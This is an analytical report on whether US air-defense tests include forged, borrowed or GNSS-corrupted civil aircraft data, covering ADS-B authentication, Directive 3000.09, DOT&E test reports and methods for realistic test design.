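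A flight plan can show that an aircraft whose identity has been borrowed should be somewhere else, and a ghost aircraft with an invented flight number should match no plan. But an attacker can copy a scheduled flight, and a genuine flight may not match its plan if it leaves late, diverts or changes aircraft at the last minute.

Either a borrowed identity or GNSS spoofing can make one address appear in two places at once. If a spoofed airliner alternately reports true and false positions, a tracking system may split it into two aircraft with the same address. PNT Labs reports that Aireon sees this increasingly often, particularly around the eastern Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Multilateration can distinguish the two cases by showing whether the signals come from one transmitter or two.

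### Authenticated and encrypted ADS-B

Authentication would let a receiver check who sent a message. Each aircraft could digitally sign its messages with a private key that only it held, and anyone could verify the signature with the matching public key. A forger without the private key could not create a convincing ghost aircraft.

Encryption serves a different purpose, hiding message contents from outsiders. Burfeind (2020) stresses in *Interoperable ADS-B Confidentiality* that an encrypted system may still accept false messages, and that an authenticated aircraft can still send false data by mistake or on purpose. For example, an airliner whose satellite navigation is being spoofed would sign its wrong position with a valid key.

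Authentication would also give limited protection against a state that disguises its own military aircraft. China would need a British key to pass a drone off as a British aircraft, but its own authorities could presumably issue the key needed to pass it off as a Chinese airliner.

Burfeind proposes encryption so that military and private flights can take part in ADS-B without revealing themselves to the public. Each aircraft would use a temporary address for one flight and encrypt selected messages. A filter on the ground would restore the real address and contents before passing them to air traffic control. Older equipment would still work, but the aircraft would first have to send its temporary key to the ground in 12 pieces, over a channel that does not confirm receipt.

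The Air Force's 2019 flights tested that step. On outbound flights, the receivers lost about 30 percent of the messages at 10 nautical miles and 84 percent at 100. If each loss is independent, the chance of receiving all 12 pieces in one attempt is

(1 − share of messages lost)¹²

which at 10 nautical miles comes to about 1.2 percent. With a directional antenna at a site shielded from Los Angeles traffic, it rose to about 12 percent. The team never received a complete set in a single attempt, partly because the equipment could not send and process messages fast enough. They did receive every piece at least once over several attempts, so a receiver that stored the pieces might eventually assemble the key. Burfeind concluded that the encryption was ready to implement but that the key transfer needed revision and more research.

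Signatures have the same problem. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, while an ADS-B message has room for 56 bits of data, so one signature would need ten messages. If 30 percent of messages were lost, all ten would arrive less than 3 percent of the time, and sending them repeatedly would add to the congestion that causes much of the loss.

Researchers have proposed a shorter method in which an aircraft attaches a code to each message and, a little later, publishes the key for checking it. The receiver has to wait for the key, and both sides need reliable clocks. Many aircraft get their time from GNSS, which spoofing can falsify.

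Since wartime IFF, aviation has also kept each new surveillance system compatible with the last. This made improvements easier to introduce, but it leaves little room for security in the existing message format. Signing messages would require states that distrust one another to recognize each other's keys, and airlines to modify aircraft that may stay in service for decades. Until nearly all of them had done so, an unsigned message would often come from an ordinary airliner, so it would not be evidence of hostility, just as a missing IFF reply is not.

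### What a mobile air-defense unit may lack

A national air-traffic network can combine many of these checks because its radars and receivers are connected and spread over hundreds of kilometers. It also has flight plans, aircraft registers and controllers who talk to the pilots. A mobile missile battery may have only its own radar, an IFF interrogator and whatever arrives over a data link.

Its receivers may also be too close together for useful multilateration. If two receivers 1 kilometer apart can measure the difference between a signal's path lengths to within 15 meters, the uncertainty in the direction of an aircraft 100 kilometers away is about 1.5 kilometers across the line of sight. With the same measurement accuracy, placing them 30 kilometers apart reduces this to about 50 meters. Two receivers give only a direction, and finding a position takes at least one more.

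Operators must also protect receivers that are spread out, keep their clocks synchronized and send their data back to the battery, possibly while both sides are jamming radio and satellite signals. If the receivers set their clocks by GPS, the interference that corrupts the airliners' reports may also stop the receivers from checking those reports.

A mobile unit must also establish its position and the direction of north each time it stops. Iran blamed the 2020 shootdown on a misalignment. Software could detect such an error by comparing many aircraft at once, because all of them would appear rotated by the same angle.

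Detection methods that use fingerprints or local interference rates need records of earlier flights. A national network can compare today's signals with months of these records, but a newly deployed battery has to obtain them from someone else or do without them.

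## Do published air-defense tests include false civil data?

Only a test can show whether a particular air-defense system and its crew would catch false civil data in time. US rules call for tests against realistic enemy countermeasures, which ought to include forged and borrowed civil identities, but the rules do not name them. In the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the entries for seven air-defense programs do not mention civil air traffic, ADS-B or false identities. Some mention electronic attack, which is a different test condition.

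### What the directive on autonomous weapons requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for US weapons that select targets automatically or help an operator select them. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when software tracks, identifies and prioritizes them. The directive therefore applies both to a missile battery that fires automatically and to one whose software only recommends a target.

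The armed services must test these weapons realistically enough to have "sufficient confidence" that they will work as anticipated against enemies who change their methods in response to the defense. The tests must assume that these enemies take "realistic and practicable countermeasures".

The Department of Defense's 2012 version was stricter in calling for testing and training to "ensure" that the weapons worked against adaptive adversaries, but that provision did not mention countermeasures. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described "sufficient confidence" as a softer requirement. It is, but no set of tests could ensure success against an enemy who keeps adapting. The new reference to countermeasures also gives testers firmer grounds for asking for false data.

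Ghost aircraft and false civil identities are clearly countermeasures if an enemy uses them against the defense. Magazu's cheap transmitter and the Chinese drone's borrowed addresses showed that both are feasible. Corrupted civil reports are harder to classify, because whoever spoofed the airliner's satellite receiver was probably targeting drones or missiles and may have been on the defender's own side. Such reports fit better under the directive's requirement that weapons work in "realistic operational environments".

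The directive does not mention civil aircraft data, so whether it requires such tests depends on how one reads its general terms. A program office could argue that it had met the requirement by testing against radar jamming and decoys. The glossary lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure but does not define spoofing. Weapons that use AI must also withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing", which testers might take to mean altered images or radar signatures rather than transponder data.

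The directive covers both errors that false civil data can cause. Its definition of an unintended engagement includes using force against objects that commanders did not intend to target, such as an airliner mistaken for a bomber. But the Department of Defense states that minimizing failures does not mean never engaging, so a system that protected airliners by sparing every track with a civil broadcast would not meet the standard if attackers could exploit that rule.

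The directive also requires the services to watch for changes in the operational environment that call for further testing, so that a weapon continues to avoid unintended engagements and resist outside interference. Widespread spoofing of airliners began in the autumn of 2023, after the directive took effect that January. If a system's testers assumed that airliners report their positions correctly, that system would be a good candidate for another test.

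Software changes can also require new tests. For example, if a program adjusted its identification rule to tolerate position mismatches near Kaliningrad, testers would have to check that the change had not weakened a critical safety feature. DOT&E can require tests of any new operating state that results.

### Which systems escape senior review

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before the military fields it. In the first review, they check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets". This requirement comes closest to protecting airliners.

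Many air-defense systems probably do not need this review. The directive exempts weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attack, if an operator supervises them and they engage only "materiel" targets. This covers the automatic modes of many missile defenses, but whether it covers attacks on crewed aircraft depends on a definition in another Pentagon document. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons.

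An exempt system must still pass legal review and realistic testing, whether or not DOT&E oversees the program. For such a system, the treatment of airliners depends heavily on what the testers include in the test plan.

The directive also applies only to the Pentagon's own weapon systems. It does not cover the checks the FAA makes on the ADS-B data it sends to NORAD, although an error those checks miss could reach a military display.

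### Guidance on testing AI and simulations

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a new instruction on operational and live-fire testing, with five manuals. According to DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the policy requires testing against the full range of kinetic threats (weapons that strike physically) and non-kinetic threats (such as jamming and cyberattack). It also requires testers to start planning when a program begins.

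The same director signed the Pentagon's first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DOT&E calls it "an initial starting point" for developing best practices. The office considers AI and complex software too complicated to test adequately in dedicated operational tests alone, and wants evidence from every stage of a system's life, including training and exercises.

That makes simulation important. Before relying on a simulation, testers must complete three steps:

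- Verification checks that the program does what its designers specified.
- Validation compares its results with the real world.
- Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is good enough for a particular use.

The third step matters for civil data because a simulation can be suitable for one use but not another. A simulation that models a missile's flight accurately may include no airliners, or only airliners whose transponders always work. DOT&E wants live data to help validate simulations. For false civil data, that would mean recordings of how real radars, receivers and software responded to it.

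A good simulation can supply conditions that a test range cannot. According to DOT&E, a simulator built for the F-35 fighter made an adequate test of the aircraft possible because it could create dense enemy defenses that testers could not assemble in the open air. Civil traffic presents a similar problem because testers would not send airliners through a live-fire range.

In its latest report, from March 2026, DOT&E said it plans to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals as part of a wider reform of how the Pentagon buys weapons. It wants to combine tests by contractors, developers and operational testers, and to find problems earlier. This could help if civil data is included in a test while engineers can still change the software. But it could also leave fewer separate tests in which someone might notice that the data is missing.

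### Electronic attack is not the same as false civil data

Someone who reads that a system passed a test "in a contested electromagnetic environment" might assume that the test included forged or corrupted civil broadcasts. To establish that such a test took place and measured the right thing, one would need evidence for four separate claims:

- The test included electronic attack, such as jamming of the defense's radar.
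- It included civil air traffic, either real or simulated.
- Some of the civil data were false.
- Testers scored automated identification or engagement under those conditions, by comparing the system's labels and firing recommendations with the ground truth.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. A jammer that hides an attacker from radar does not create a false airliner or change the identity that any aircraft reports. The radar may resist the jamming and track every aircraft accurately while the software still labels a disguised drone as neutral.

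Civil traffic can also be present without being part of the test. The Army tests several air-defense systems at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and a radar there could pick up airliners outside the range's closed airspace. Some of those airliners might be broadcasting degraded data, as aircraft in the wider region did during the GPS jamming tests that Shin and Son studied. This would matter to an air-defense test only if the system being tested received the broadcasts and the testers recorded how it handled them.

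A test that includes deliberately false civil data could still fail to measure how well a system identifies aircraft. If testers scored only whether missiles hit their targets, a system could get a perfect score while labeling half of the airliners as suspect.

### What the test office reported

The seven entries cover most layers of US ground and naval air defense, but their testing had reached different stages. The Army's command system, IBCS, connects radars and missile launchers into one network. LTAMDS is a new radar for Patriot missiles, and Sentinel A4 is a radar for short- and medium-range defense. IFPC is a launcher that currently fires Sidewinder missiles. DE M-SHORAD was an experimental laser vehicle for defense against drones and other nearby threats.

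The Aegis combat system controls a warship's radars and weapons, and the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) lets ships and aircraft combine their sensor data.

In the table, "stated" means DOT&E reports the condition as part of a completed test, and "partly stated" means it describes the condition as planned or recommended.

| Program | Electronic attack | GNSS interference | Civil traffic | ADS-B | False identity |
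|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTAMDS | Stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| IBCS | Partly stated (planned) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sentinel A4 | Partly stated (planned) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| IFPC | Partly stated (recommended) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aegis | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
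| CEC | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| DE M-SHORAD | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Patriot has no entry of its own in the Army chapter, although parts of it appear under IBCS and LTAMDS. The table covers only these program entries for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Earlier annual reports, or the separate chapter on the Missile Defense System, might describe other tests of the same equipment.

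The electronic-warfare tests could have included GPS jamming, since the term is broad enough to cover it, but the entries do not mention it. Jamming the defender's GPS would still be a different test from giving the defender false reports from airliners.

### How far the individual tests went

Tests of the LTAMDS radar provide the clearest evidence of electronic attack. From July to December 2024, the Army tested three prototypes in live events that included electronic attack and stand-ins for ballistic missiles, aircraft and cruise missiles. DOT&E's detailed assessment is in a classified report, and its public entry does not include the type of electronic attack or how the radar's data affected identification.

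The Army plans to send two LTAMDS radars to Guam in fiscal year 2027. The tests meant to support that decision will not include cybersecurity testing or a combined test of cyberattack and electronic warfare. Guam has an international airport, so crews there will have to distinguish threats from civil traffic.

In the Army's network, a false identity could do the most damage in IBCS, because the system combines tracks from several radars and crews use it to identify and engage aircraft. Its latest operational test began at White Sands in June 2025. The plan included simulated battles using real equipment and software, sustained operations with live aircraft, a missile launch, and a separate cyber and electronic-warfare test. The live flights would be a good opportunity to include civil identities, but the entry does not describe the aircraft or what they transmitted.

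Problems with the simulation meant to provide a realistic threat delayed the start of the IBCS test. The Army could not fix all the problems and planned to repeat some of the simulated battles in early 2026.

The Army completed the first phase of the Sentinel A4 radar's operational test in April 2025, but without production-standard radars, a realistic network, or the weapon systems that would use the radar's data. A test like that can measure tracking, but it can't show whether a wrong identity would lead to an engagement.

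The Army promised cyber and electronic-warfare testing in the second phase but planned to run it separately from the test of the IFPC launcher, which Sentinel A4 is meant to support. The launcher test was due to start six weeks later at the same site. DOT&E asked the Army to consider delaying its decision on full production by three months so that it could test the two systems together.

IFPC's own trial, from July to November 2024, provided little evidence about identification. The Army changed every missile flight test it carried out and canceled another, multi-target test. Firing at a single known target on a closed range can show whether the missile works, but the crew has almost no chance of mistaking the target for a civil aircraft. The simulation failed to produce a missile flight for most of the engagements the crew ordered, so DOT&E based its assessment of the system's effectiveness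 on two live missile tests.

DOT&E recommended further live tests of IFPC against multiple threats, with cyberattack and electronic warfare. Those tests would be more realistic, but the threats could all be enemy drones. Unless the tests also included an airliner, they would not test the ability to tell a drone from an airliner.

In March 2025 the Navy tested Aegis and CEC on the cruiser USS Chosin, the same class of ship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In some of the exercises, Chosin and the destroyer USS Mustin tracked aircraft or other objects together. The exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC, but DOT&E's public account does not explain what went wrong. Mechanical and electrical faults on Chosin also shortened the test.

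CEC transmits IFF measurements as well as radar data. This can help one ship identify an aircraft that another ship has interrogated, but it could also spread an IFF reply matched to the wrong track. Testing for this error is reasonable given Iran Air 655, but the published account gives no result for such a test.

The laser vehicle never had a full operational test. The Army sent four prototypes overseas in February 2024, a month before DOT&E began overseeing the program, and used three prototypes in a training exercise in June 2025. The Army then dropped the program, and DOT&E canceled its planned report.

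### GPS tests of the defender's own equipment

GPS jamming is a familiar test condition elsewhere in the US Army. According to DOT&E, the Army completed operational tests of a GPS receiver for soldiers in November 2023 and of one for vehicles in February 2024. Both should provide a reliable position despite enemy interference. DOT&E also recommended test launches of the new Precision Strike Missile to measure how GPS jamming affects its accuracy and lethality.

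These tests concern the position of the soldier, vehicle or missile that carries the receiver. An air-defense crew could have perfect GPS reception and still receive false positions from spoofed airliners. The Army's experience with jamming would help it set up a test with such false positions, but success with its own receivers does not show whether a crew can cope with them.

### What testers say they lack

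DOT&E also describes weaknesses in test ranges and equipment. The Army no longer has its own fighters to play enemy aircraft when it evaluates how air defenses track and identify targets and resist jamming, so it has to borrow them from other services. The Navy's target drones need better electronic-warfare equipment to provoke realistic responses from a ship.

Ranges also need more varied jammers and a realistic density of radio signals. DOT&E wants mobile receivers to record what each transmitter sent, so that analysts can reconstruct the test. Without those recordings, it would be hard in a test of false civil data to tell whether the software had misread a true broadcast or correctly read a false one.

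The office's list of aircraft for tests consists mainly of enemy fighters, bombers, helicopters and missiles. For cyber ranges, the office asks for both neutral and malicious traffic, so that operators have to tell them apart. Air-defense crews also have to distinguish neutral aircraft from hostile ones, but the office does not ask for neutral aircraft in its discussion of air targets.

Testers sometimes run operational tests in civil surroundings. Army helicopter crews flew near Los Angeles to see how a new radar-warning receiver would cope with the city's many signals. The receiver warns pilots of hostile radars, so the flights did not test air-defense identification.

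Simulation could provide the missing airliners without endangering passengers. DOT&E notes that evaluating an integrated air defense requires a joint simulation of several services' sensors, weapons and command networks. The Army's current problems with IBCS, IFPC and LTAMDS make that harder. The simulation used for the LTAMDS test lacked valid accreditation, so it could not be used to assess performance against tactical ballistic missiles. The Navy expects to accredit its simulation for the newest version of Aegis in fiscal year 2028.

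Identification might still be tested in simulation despite these failures. Software chooses a label before a missile is launched, so a poor model of missile flight might not affect that choice. But testers would have to validate the simulated civil traffic and the path its data take to the defense, then show that the resulting labels matched those of the real system.

### Why a requirement does not prove that a test took place

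The directive establishes what the services are supposed to do, but finding out what they did requires both the test plan and a record of its execution, as the 2025 entries show.

The Army did not follow the approved plan for LTAMDS because of limitations in the radar and the range. In the IFPC trial, the loading vehicles broke down and the crew completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads. In March 2025 DOT&E told the Army that its plan for the first phase of the Sentinel A4 test was inadequate, citing a lack of money and suitable equipment, but the Army went ahead. Planned targets and reloads can drop out of a test, so a planned scenario with false transponder data can too.

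Equipment can also reach troops before its main test. The Army deployed IFPC prototypes to South Korea in fiscal year 2025, while it was still planning the system's initial operational test for the following year. Commanders may reasonably accept the risk of early deployment when they need a defense quickly. But a system's deployment is then only weak evidence of how its testers treated civil identities.

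### Why public silence does not prove that no test took place

DOT&E's public entries are only a few pages long, and many of the results are in classified reports, as is the case for IBCS, LTAMDS, IFPC and one version of Aegis. The armed forces also have good reasons to keep quiet about false civil data, since an enemy could learn from published test results which disguises work and which ones the defense already recognizes.

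Bayes' rule shows how much the silence should count. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts with even odds that a given system has faced false civil data in a test. If DOT&E would mention such a test in one public entry out of five, silence changes the odds to

1 × (0.8/1) = 0.8 to 1

so the probability falls only from 50 to about 44 percent. If the office would mention it nine times out of ten, the odds become 0.1 to 1 and the probability falls to about 9 percent. Outsiders do not know the true rate of disclosure, but the LTAMDS entry suggests that it is low for details. DOT&E disclosed that there had been electronic attack without describing it.

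The seven entries that don't mention civil identities are also not independent evidence, because the same office wrote them under similar security rules. One decision not to discuss them could explain all seven omissions.

Still, DOT&E's silence on civil traffic is some evidence that its staff don't consider the lack of it a major weakness in air-defense testing. DOT&E openly reports many embarrassing problems, including missing aircraft, failed simulations and canceled tests, so one might otherwise expect at least a general request for civil traffic, like the one for neutral traffic on cyber ranges. The staff may not see it as a priority, may already have what they need, or may discuss it only in classified reports.

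Public information about some programs may become scarcer. In July 2025 DOT&E ended its oversight of the Sidewinder missile that IFPC uses, because the missile's development had stabilized. A restructuring also left the office short of staff that year, and it could not observe one test of military medical software. The same shortage could reduce independent scrutiny of other programs.

### Exercises and tests outside the United States

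The American entries don't show whether other countries' tests included false civil data. NATO air-defense exercises and British, other European or Israeli trials may have used such data, and so may Bold Quest, a series of US-led multinational exercises on combat identification. Finding out would require documents on each exercise or trial.

A report of a successful exchange of Mode 5 replies between allies would show that friendly forces can recognize one another, but not how they treat an airliner reporting a wrong position or a drone transmitting an airliner's address. The presence of civil air traffic controllers in an exercise would be more relevant, but they might be there only to keep real airliners at a safe distance.

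Exercises also differ from operational tests in what they record. They are usually held mainly to train people or to check that equipment from several countries can work together. Organizers may know exactly which aircraft took part but not save every label the software assigned or how long an operator took to correct it. An exercise could therefore include a convincing false identity without measuring how well the defense handled it.

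DOT&E is trying to make more use of such events. It says it is drawing on training and exercises for data that can help validate simulations, and that it has signed an agreement with Japan that allows joint test projects. Multinational exercises could be particularly useful for testing civil identification, because allies in the Baltic or the Middle East may have recorded months of corrupted reports from real airliners. Testers could use those recordings only if the allies agreed to share them, along with radar data that show where the aircraft really were.

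## How can a test represent false civil data realistically?

A test of false civil data has to give an air-defense system and its crew the same inputs they would get in service. The testers also need their own record, called the ground truth, of what each aircraft really was and where it flew. No single method combines realistic signals, realistic traffic and a complete ground truth at a cost that allows thousands of runs, so a sound test uses several methods.

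### What each method reproduces

| Method | What it reproduces | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Any mix of traffic, attackers and interference, with a complete ground truth | Faults and habits that nobody thought to model |
| Replay of recorded traffic | Real routes, delays, gaps and errors | Reactions to the defense, and often the true positions |
| Real equipment fed with simulated signals | How actual receivers, transponders and software behave | Distance, terrain and most of the surrounding traffic |
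| Live flight | Real radar echoes and radio conditions | Rare events, large numbers of aircraft and anything too dangerous to do near other traffic |

Simulation is the easiest method to repeat, but its designers decide how many errors the traffic data contains. If every simulated airliner has a perfect transponder, the software can treat any mismatch as an attack and get a perfect score. Replaying recorded traffic avoids this because the recordings include errors from real aircraft. But a recorded pilot cannot answer a radio call, so replay is better for testing how the system labels aircraft than for testing the checks a crew makes afterwards. Having someone play the pilot or the air traffic controller can partly make up for this.

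Testers must also choose where to insert the false data. A false report typed straight into the display software skips the receiver and any civil authority that would have filtered it. Such a test can show how a crew reacts to the report, but not how likely the report is to reach them.

### Altering recorded traffic

*Test Data Generation for False Data Injection Attack Testing* (Cretin, Vernotte and colleagues, 2020) describes a method from the French research institute FEMTO-ST. The tester starts with a recording of real ADS-B traffic and lists the changes to make, giving the type, time window and affected aircraft for each. A program then applies these changes and leaves all other messages as they were. It can produce most of the attacks that Schäfer and colleagues described, such as ghost aircraft, altered paths and missing messages. It can also split one aircraft into many conflicting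 tracks or insert an aircraft from another recording.

To move an aircraft, the program draws a smooth curve through points that the tester chooses, then calculates the speed, heading and rate of climb from that curve. The false values therefore agree with one another, unlike those of Magazu's ghosts. The list of changes is also an exact record of what the testers falsified, but it is not a complete ground truth because the original recording may already contain wrong positions.

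The method can produce the ADS-B part of all three cases of false civil data. But it works on decoded messages, so the altered recording has no radio signal whose strength or direction could be checked. Air-defense testers would also have to create matching radar and IFF data.

Cretin and colleagues acknowledge two limits on realism. Their program moves an aircraft by editing its existing messages, so if the new path is longer, the aircraft can need an impossible speed to cover it in the same time. They also consider the smooth curves too imprecise to give enough confidence in a critical system, and suggest using a separate aircraft simulator to produce the paths.

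They tried the method on a published detector by Habler and Shabtai, a neural network that learns to reproduce short sequences of messages from normal flights. It raises an alarm when it reproduces a sequence badly. The team recreated Habler and Shabtai's five kinds of anomaly, and the detector caught four. It failed to detect the fifth, in which four of every five messages were missing, possibly because the two teams' recordings had different gaps between messages.

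The team then altered nearly 5,000 messages from a flight between Oslo and Paris, shifting the aircraft's reported position about 100 kilometers off its path for at least 60 percent of the flight. The detector's anomaly score stayed well below the alarm threshold. One flight is too few to estimate a miss rate, but it shows that the detector's success with familiar anomalies did not extend to this new one.

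The alteration also made the data smoother than a real flight's, and a person could see this on a graph. The team suggests adding noise. Without it, software trained on such files might learn to recognize the program that made them and miss a real deception.

### Real avionics in a shielded box

*Building an Avionics Laboratory for Cybersecurity Testing* (Strohmeier, Granger and colleagues, 2022) describes a Swiss laboratory that tests certified aircraft equipment. Skeptics had dismissed much of the earlier security research because it used simulated hardware. The team bought a navigation unit, a transponder and a collision-avoidance unit, and had a certified avionics company connect them as they would be in an aircraft.

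The antennas are real, and metal enclosures keep the test signals from escaping. A laptop supplies the data normally provided by instruments that aren't useful in a stationary laboratory, such as the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

The first GPS spoofing attempts failed for no apparent reason. At one stage the navigation unit accepted one false signal and then no more until someone restarted it. Longer experiments gave the team full control over the position the unit calculated. The manufacturer's support staff had said that the unit followed the published standard exactly, so a simulation written from that standard might not have reproduced these failures.

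The false position also went into the transponder's own ADS-B messages. The laboratory can therefore produce a corrupted civil report by recreating its cause, and the report carries the quality values that real equipment sends in that situation. Testers who type in a false position have to guess those values.

In a second experiment, the team sent false ADS-B messages for an aircraft on a collision course. The cockpit display marked it as a traffic warning, as designed, but gave no order to climb or descend. The collision-avoidance unit issues such orders only after exchanging signals with the other aircraft's transponder, and the false aircraft had none. A test that falsified only ADS-B would miss differences like this between data sources.

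Strohmeier and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism, cost and complexity. Their laboratory represents one aircraft, with equipment usually found in medium-sized aircraft and helicopters. To simulate dozens of airliners, testers could record how a few real units behave under interference and use those recordings in the simulation. Testers could treat the defense's own receivers, interrogators and displays in the same way.

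### Why live jamming is constrained

On May 14, 2026, a Beechcraft King Air flying to collect a patient struck a mountain in New Mexico before dawn, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. A military jamming exercise at White Sands Missile Range had knocked out its GPS, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026).

The FAA had warned pilots about the military GPS jamming, and controllers could ask the military to stop it. According to the timeline in KVIA's *Military GPS jamming linked to deadly plane crash in Capitan Mountains area* (2026), the crew reported losing GPS at midnight, and air traffic control asked for the jamming to stop. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one needed extra help to navigate. At 12:08 the medical crew said they could see Ruidoso, the town near their destination. At 12:10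 a supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming. The last tracking data from the aircraft are from 12:15.

According to WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board attributed the GPS failure to the jamming in a preliminary report in June but left the cause of the crash to a final report due in 2027. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the outlet that the loss of GPS "should not result in the loss of an airplane" and that there must be more to the accident. The crew could have used ground-based navigation and had chosen to approach by sight.

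In August, *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (Walsh, 2026) reported that investigators were still examining whether the exercise had contributed to the accident. In early November, Uno TV's *Accidentes aéreos en EE.UU* (2026) still cited only the preliminary report.

Whatever the cause, the exercise affected at least four uninvolved aircraft despite the warning. Attack of the Fanboy's *A medevac crew lost their navigation during a military signal test* gives the radius of the affected area as 240 miles (about 390 kilometers) and says the order to stop took four minutes to get through. The article is a weak source because it relies on other outlets' reports, but the radius is plausible because it lies within the radio horizon of an airliner at cruising height. Testers could hardly keep traffic out of an area that size, as they can with a missile range.

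The crash also shows why a live test needs separate recorders on board. KVIA reports large gaps in the aircraft's ADS-B record, and a second tracking device gave altitudes about 600 feet higher. If testers used ADS-B as the ground truth, they would be judging the system against the data they meant to falsify.

Live flights are still useful for testing conditions that don't require jamming. A military aircraft over a closed range can broadcast a false identity if the aviation authorities agree, much as the US Air Force's T-38 did in 2019. For GNSS interference, it is safer to produce the real signals inside a shielded enclosure or replay recordings from places where interference already happens.

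### One scenario in four versions

In this invented scenario, a missile battery defends a port under "weapons tight" orders. Sixty airliners fly along two air routes nearby. A civil cargo turboprop has diverted to the port's airport because of bad weather and has no current flight plan. A hostile drone approaches at 80 meters a second, about as fast as the turboprop. In the unaltered version, the drone broadcasts nothing. The battery must stop it before it comes within 20 kilometers.

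The battery's camera can recognize an aircraft's type from 40 kilometers away but can examine only one aircraft at a time. The drone takes 250 seconds to fly from 40 to 20 kilometers away, so the crew has about four minutes to point the camera at it, identify it and fire. All four versions use the same flight paths, so testers can attribute any difference in results to the false data.

| | Unaltered baseline | Ghost aircraft | False civil identity | Corrupted civil reports |
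|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 61 civil aircraft and 1 hostile drone | The same, and a ghost that appears to approach the port | The same; the drone uses the identity of a turboprop parked elsewhere | The same; GNSS spoofing affects 40 airliners |
| Primary radar | 62 echoes | 62 echoes, none at the ghost's position | 62 echoes | 62 echoes at the true positions |
| Secondary radar | 61 civil replies | 61 civil replies | 62 civil replies, 1 with a false identity | 61 civil replies from the true positions |
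| Military IFF | No replies | No replies | No replies | No replies |
| ADS-B | 61 true reports | 61 true reports and 1 ghost | 62 true positions, 1 false identity | 21 true positions, 40 false ones |
| Multilateration | Agrees with ADS-B | Places the ghost's transmitter on the ground | Agrees with ADS-B | Fails, because its receivers set their clocks by GNSS |
| Flight plans | Missing for the turboprop and the drone | Also missing for the ghost | Missing for the turboprop; the drone's borrowed identity has no flight that day | Match the radar tracks of the 60 airliners |
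| Camera | Shows the type of any aircraft within range | Shows empty sky at the ghost's position | Shows a military drone | Shows airliners at the echoes and empty sky at false positions |
| Correct response | Label the civil aircraft neutral; identify and stop the drone | Mark the ghost as unconfirmed; stop the drone on time | Withhold the neutral label until the camera check, then stop the drone; spare the turboprop | Recognize interference; keep the airliners neutral; stop the drone |
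| Score | Wrongful engagements, whether the drone gets through, time to each correct label | The same, plus camera time and delay caused by the ghost | The same, plus how long the drone keeps a neutral label | The same, plus the share of affected airliners labeled suspect or hostile |

In every version, the crew fails if it fires at a civil aircraft or lets the drone come within 20 kilometers. A crew that treats every unplanned flight as an attacker is less likely to pass, because the turboprop is a civil aircraft on an unplanned flight. In the false-identity version, the turboprop and the drone fly at similar speeds and both send plausible civil broadcasts, so the crew has to use the camera to tell them apart.

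The crew must be able to reach the correct response from the evidence they have. If clouds blocked the camera and the drone's disguise were perfect, a crew could reasonably leave the track as unknown. The testers should decide what counts as correct in such cases before the run, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever the crew did.

In the version with corrupted civil reports, a single simulation setting should control everything the interference affects. Real spoofing often makes many aircraft report the same false location. If testers instead gave each of the 40 airliners an independent random error, the reports would look like unrelated faults, and software that searched for a common pattern would find none. If testers shifted the 40 positions but left the GNSS-timed multilateration network working, the test would be too easy, because the crew would have a check that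 the interference should have removed.

Testers need to trace what each data source depends on. During satellite-navigation interference, the primary radar should still measure echoes correctly, but a mobile battery that finds its own position by GNSS might plot them in the wrong place. Pilots who have lost GPS may also keep air traffic control busy just when the battery is trying to reach it. Some aircraft in the test should be unaffected, because real avionics react differently to the same interference.

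### Disguises that change between runs

If the ghost aircraft always uses the same address, developers can pass the test by blocking that address. If the test uses ten known addresses, a system that blocks those ten would score perfectly, but the result would not show whether it could detect an eleventh. Machine-learning software could learn this shortcut without anyone intending it.

The French experiment is a milder example. The detector had learned from normal flights, so it had not memorized the five anomalies, but the fact that it caught four of them did not predict how it would respond to the new path.

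A better test uses an independent team that changes the deception after studying each result. If a speed check exposes the drone's borrowed identity, the team can choose an aircraft of similar speed. If the crew starts distrusting every unplanned flight, the team can add more civil flights with genuine reasons to divert. Because the team soon removes any clue that is easy to change, this tests whether the system relies on evidence that is hard to fake.

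The team should use only methods that a real adversary could plausibly use, and it should record every change. Developers should not change the software during a round of runs, or nobody will know which version produced which result. The team should also mix in unaltered runs at random so that the crew cannot assume that something is false.

Testers can't use these revised runs to estimate how often the system would fail in service, because the team deliberately looks for weak points. A system that failed 3 of 20 such runs would not necessarily fail 15 percent of the time in service. To estimate that rate, testers need a separate set of runs, drawn at random from a description of expected conditions and kept secret from the developers.

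### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system makes no wrongful engagement in n independent trials. If the true probability of one in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For small values of p,

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty clean trials therefore give a bound of about 10 percent, and 300 give about 1 percent. A bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials. If the system makes one wrongful engagement, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same target then requires about 4,700 trials in all.

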